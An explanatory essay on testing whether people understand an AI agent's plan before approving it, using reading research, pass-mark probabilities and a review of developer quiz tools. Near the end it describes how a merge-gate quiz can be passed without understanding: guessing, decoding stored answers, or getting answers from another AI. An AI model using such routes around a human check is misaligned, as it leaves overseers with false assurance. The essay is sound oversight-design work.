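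Cerdán, Máñez and Serrano-Mendizábal, in *Reading from multiple documents*, found the same with 70 secondary school students who read three short texts about witch-hunts. On questions that a single text could answer, students who had the texts available scored 83% and those without them scored 61%. On questions that required combining texts, the two groups scored 39% and 40%.

An easy text may be an exception. Guerrero and Wiley describe a 2007 experiment in which Ozuru and four colleagues gave undergraduates a text at a 14-year-old's reading level. Access to the text improved scores on both kinds of question.

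The manager will have the plan on his screen at work. If he also has it during the check, a right answer to "When does the sync stop?" shows only that he can find the line, and Marta loses her one advantage over Joel. So he should have the plan for the inference and anomaly questions, which resemble his job.

Recall questions are still useful if he answers them before he gets the plan back, because they show whether he read it at all. He doesn't need to remember exact times. If he says that the agent deletes the old database "a few hours after the switch", he has read the plan, but if he didn't know that it deletes anything, he should go back and read it.

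The clinic wants to know whether the manager can judge this plan with it open in front of him, so the check should not hide the plan throughout. *Assessing the format of the presentation of text* (2007) found that the computerised reading test it describes predicted comprehension best when readers could not see the text. That would be a reason to hide the plan throughout if the clinic wanted to know who reads well in general.

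### Now or later?

Cerdán and colleagues also had their students write down everything they remembered a day later. The students who answered questions with the texts in view recalled no more, on average, than those who answered from memory. A good score with the plan visible therefore doesn't show that the reviewer will remember the plan later.

This doesn't matter for most reviewers, who can take the check right after reading, since the agent can't start until the check is over. It does matter for whoever will answer the phone if the new server fails. That person should get one or two new what-if questions in the evening and keep the table that follows the bookings within reach.

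### Multiple choice or written answers, and who marks them

In *Comparing Comprehension Measured by Multiple-Choice and Open-Ended Questions* (Ozuru, Briner and colleagues, 2013), people explained selected sentences while reading a short text, then answered the same questions in both formats. Their open-ended scores correlated with how well they had explained the sentences, while their multiple-choice scores correlated with how much they already knew about the subject. A database administrator might therefore do well on a multiple-choice check because of her experience with other plans.

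Written answers can also reveal gaps in understanding that finished work hides. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) asked beginners to explain programs they had just submitted, and a third struggled. Good answers were also more closely related to later success on the course than submitting a correct program was.

Somebody has to mark written answers, so a mix of written and multiple-choice questions is more practical. The questions about Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev work well as multiple choice, and reviewers can answer two of the what-if questions in a sentence or two.

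Markers need to have the answer from the plan map in front of them and agree on what counts as right. Guerrero and Wiley's two raters sorted students' explanations into good ones, which stated a correct cause and effect, and poor ones, which mostly repeated surface details. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cerdán and colleagues wrote model answers with partial credit, and two of them marked a fifth of the papers together until they agreed at least 90% of the time. At the clinic, the administrator and the reception manager could mark the first few answers together and then take turns.

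A language model could do some of the marking if the clinic first compares its marks with a person's. Balepur and colleagues did this for the web games in their study, and the model's marks agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's (a kappa of 0.96). But the model was checking code against a list of 15 requirements, and a manager's explanation of a sync is harder to judge. The agent that wrote the plan shouldn't do any of the marking, for the same reason that it shouldn't write the answer key.

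### Where to set the pass mark

Suppose that a reviewer has the same chance *p* of getting each of eight questions right, and that the answers are independent, so that getting one right or wrong doesn't change the chance on the next. The probability of exactly *k* right answers is then

C(8, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁸⁻ᵏ,

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from eight. If the pass mark is six, a good reviewer with an 85% chance on each question gets exactly six right 23.8% of the time, seven 38.5% and eight 27.2%. Together that makes about 89%. The next table does the same for a weak reviewer with a 45% chance on each question, and for someone who guesses among four options.

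| Rule | Good reviewer (85%) | Weak reviewer (45%) | Guesser (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 98% | 26% | 3% |
| 6 of 8 | 89% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 7 of 8 | 66% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 94% | 43% | 16% |
| 3 of 3 | 61% | 9% | 2% |

Requiring six correct answers out of eight is a reasonable compromise. A three-question check has no good pass mark. If the clinic requires all three, it lets through as many weak reviewers as the eight-question check, but it turns away 39% of the good ones instead of 11%. If it requires only two, nearly half of the weak reviewers pass.

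This arithmetic is also the reason to leave recall questions out of the total. If two of the eight were recall questions, Marta would get both right and need only four of the other six. With a 45% chance on each of those, she would pass 26% of the time instead of 9%.

The assumption that answers are independent needs some care, but it held up well in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023), where 291 students answered up to three computer-generated questions about programs they had written. The success rates on the three questions were 86%, 85% and 96%. If the answers were independent, about 28% of the students would have missed at least one question, and 27% did. A rule requiring three out of three would have failed more than a quarter of the class, although all but 13 of the students had submitted programs that passed every test. Some of those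 who failed would have had a real gap in their knowledge and others would have slipped once, and three questions aren't enough to distinguish the two groups.

The clinic's questions could easily break the assumption, because so many of them depend on which way the sync copies. If all eight depended on that one fact, a reviewer would get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the weak reviewer would pass 45% of the time. This can be fixed by spreading the questions over the plan map so that no more than two or three depend on the same entry.

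Retakes also raise the pass rate. If the weak reviewer can take the six-of-eight check twice, with new questions each time, his chance of passing at least once rises from 9% to 17%, even if he learns nothing in between. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority limits retakes of the appropriateness test that ordinary investors must pass before buying certain high-risk products without advice. According to Capital Law's *New rules on financial promotion of high-risk investments*, investors who fail twice must wait 24 hours between further attempts, and the firm must not tell them which answers counted against them.

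The clinic, however, wants the manager to understand the plan by the evening, so it should explain his mistakes and then ask about other moments in the night. One retake is enough.

### Reading the scores by type

The total decides whether a reviewer passes. The separate scores suggest what to do about one who doesn't.

| Recall | Inference | Anomaly | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
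| High | Low | Low | Remembers the steps but hasn't connected them | Ask for an explanation, then ask new questions |
| High | High | Low | Can reason about the plan when asked, but doesn't look for trouble unprompted | Add a second reviewer |
| Low | High | High | Understands the plan and forgets details | Approve, with the plan in view |
| Low | Low | Low | Hasn't read the plan, or can't follow it | Reread; if that fails, simplify the plan or refuse it |

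These scores come from very few questions. A good reviewer will get at least four of the six inference questions right about 95% of the time, but will miss at least one of the two anomaly questions 28% of the time, so one missed anomaly is a reason to ask another question before drawing a conclusion.

Rereading the plan is unlikely to help a reviewer like Marta, who has high recall and low inference scores and already knows the plan by heart. Guerrero and Wiley describe an experiment from 2013 in which students who explained short science texts did better on both recall and inference questions than students who reread them. In their own second experiment, 48 undergraduates wrote an explanation of each text. Half of them also reread it with a researcher, who stopped them at five points to ask how the passage helped them understand the subject. Among students whose written explanations were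 poor, those who got these prompts did considerably better on inference questions (*d* = 0.89). The prompts did not help students who wrote good explanations.

The clinic could stop Marta at the 22:00, 02:00 and 06:00 lines and ask her to explain where a booking made then would go. If she still can't answer new questions afterwards, someone else should approve the plan.

A reviewer who does well on inference but misses the anomalies may promise to be more careful, but confidence is a poor guide to performance. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

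A second reviewer is a better safeguard, provided they study the plan before hearing the first one's opinion. If each independently misses 40% of faults, only 16% get past both. Two people with the same background tend to miss the same faults, so the administrator should pair with the reception manager rather than another administrator.

If a reviewer scores low on everything, including the recall questions, he probably skimmed the plan and needs time to read it. If several people have read it properly and still do badly, the plan is too hard to follow. Balepur and colleagues noticed that students who used agents understood their code better when the agent had written simpler code, though they compared students' sessions and didn't run an experiment on simplicity.

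The easiest way to simplify the clinic's plan is to move the 06:00 deletion into a separate plan a week later. The reviewer would then have one less thing to predict, and the old database would still exist if he were wrong. If nobody can pass the check even then, the clinic should refuse the plan, because a night's delay would do much less harm than losing the bookings.

### Tools that already question people

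Several tools for programmers already do something like this. Microsoft's *Comprehension Checkpoints* describes the checks in DevSquad Copilot, a set of AI coding agents. Before a task of medium or high impact, the agent lists the files it will change and summarises its approach. The developer then has to describe the change briefly, or reply "reviewed, proceed" if they have already analysed the plan. The agent doesn't accept "ok" or "go".

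The description is a weak test because the developer can reword the summary above it. "Reviewed, proceed" tests nothing, since Marta, or someone who had not opened the plan, could type it as easily as Joel. Salerno and colleagues found that 73.9% of the practitioners they surveyed review their agent's changes by hand, but they warn that people who review an agent's actions can't necessarily anticipate them.

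*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone who understands nothing about an agent's output can satisfy any process that asks only for approval or rejection. It adds that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. At the clinic, "reviewed, proceed" would be a good last step for a manager whose answers to the ten questions were already on file.

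After the work is done, DevSquad's agent asks the developer three more questions. sphinx-ci is a free tool that writes quizzes about proposed code changes, and its page, *The Sphinx that makes you understand your own code*, gives three sample questions. The six questions compare as follows.

| Tool | Question, in brief | Type | Level it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Where does the feature start in the code? | Recall | Textbase |
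| Microsoft | Which test covers the main error? | Recall, mostly | Textbase |
| Microsoft | What happens if a critical dependency fails? | Inference (what-if) | Situation model |
| sphinx-ci | A payment function catches errors but doesn't pass them on. What is the impact? | Inference | Situation model, but general knowledge may do |
| sphinx-ci | A new access point has no login check. What is the risk? | Inference | General knowledge is enough |
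| sphinx-ci | The default number of retries drops from 3 to 0. What happens to existing users? | Inference | Situation model, but general knowledge may do |

Microsoft's what-if question is the best of its three, but it comes after the code is written, too late to affect the approval. sphinx-ci's samples are sensibly about consequences, but each includes the important fact about the change. A programmer who had never seen the change could answer the one about the login check. The first two samples would work better as anomaly questions, with the faulty code on the screen and no hint about what is wrong.

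Microsoft justifies the checkpoints by saying that developers who delegate code to AI without engaging with it retain 17% less knowledge. This matches Shen and Tamkin's result, but their experiment didn't test checkpoints.

IslandBytes describes a stricter tool in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*. When a programmer proposes a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and combine code, the AI model Claude writes three multiple-choice questions about it. The change can't go in until the programmer has answered all three correctly. IslandBytes says that the questions require reading the code, but good recall questions require that too, so it doesn't guarantee that the questions test understanding.

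The gate requires three correct answers out of three, which would be hard on good reviewers if authors couldn't retry as often as they like. The questions stay the same until the code changes, and with four options each there are only 64 possible sets of answers, so a patient guesser will eventually pass. An author could pass faster by reading the correct answers, which the gate stores in the same comment as the questions, hidden from view but in a standard encoding that any programmer can reverse. Only the author's account can submit answers, but the author could get them from a colleague or another AI. The gate may be good enough to make honest people stop and think, but the clinic couldn't rely on a pass as evidence of understanding.

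*PR Quiz*, by the developer dkamm, is closer to what the clinic needs because it questions the human reviewer of an agent's code and by default allows only three attempts in ten minutes. But it starts after the reviewer has approved the change, and by default it skips changes of fewer than 100 lines, while the clinic's plan has six. Microsoft instead chooses checkpoints by impact, so fixing a typo needs none and changing a database's structure needs all of them, however short the change is.
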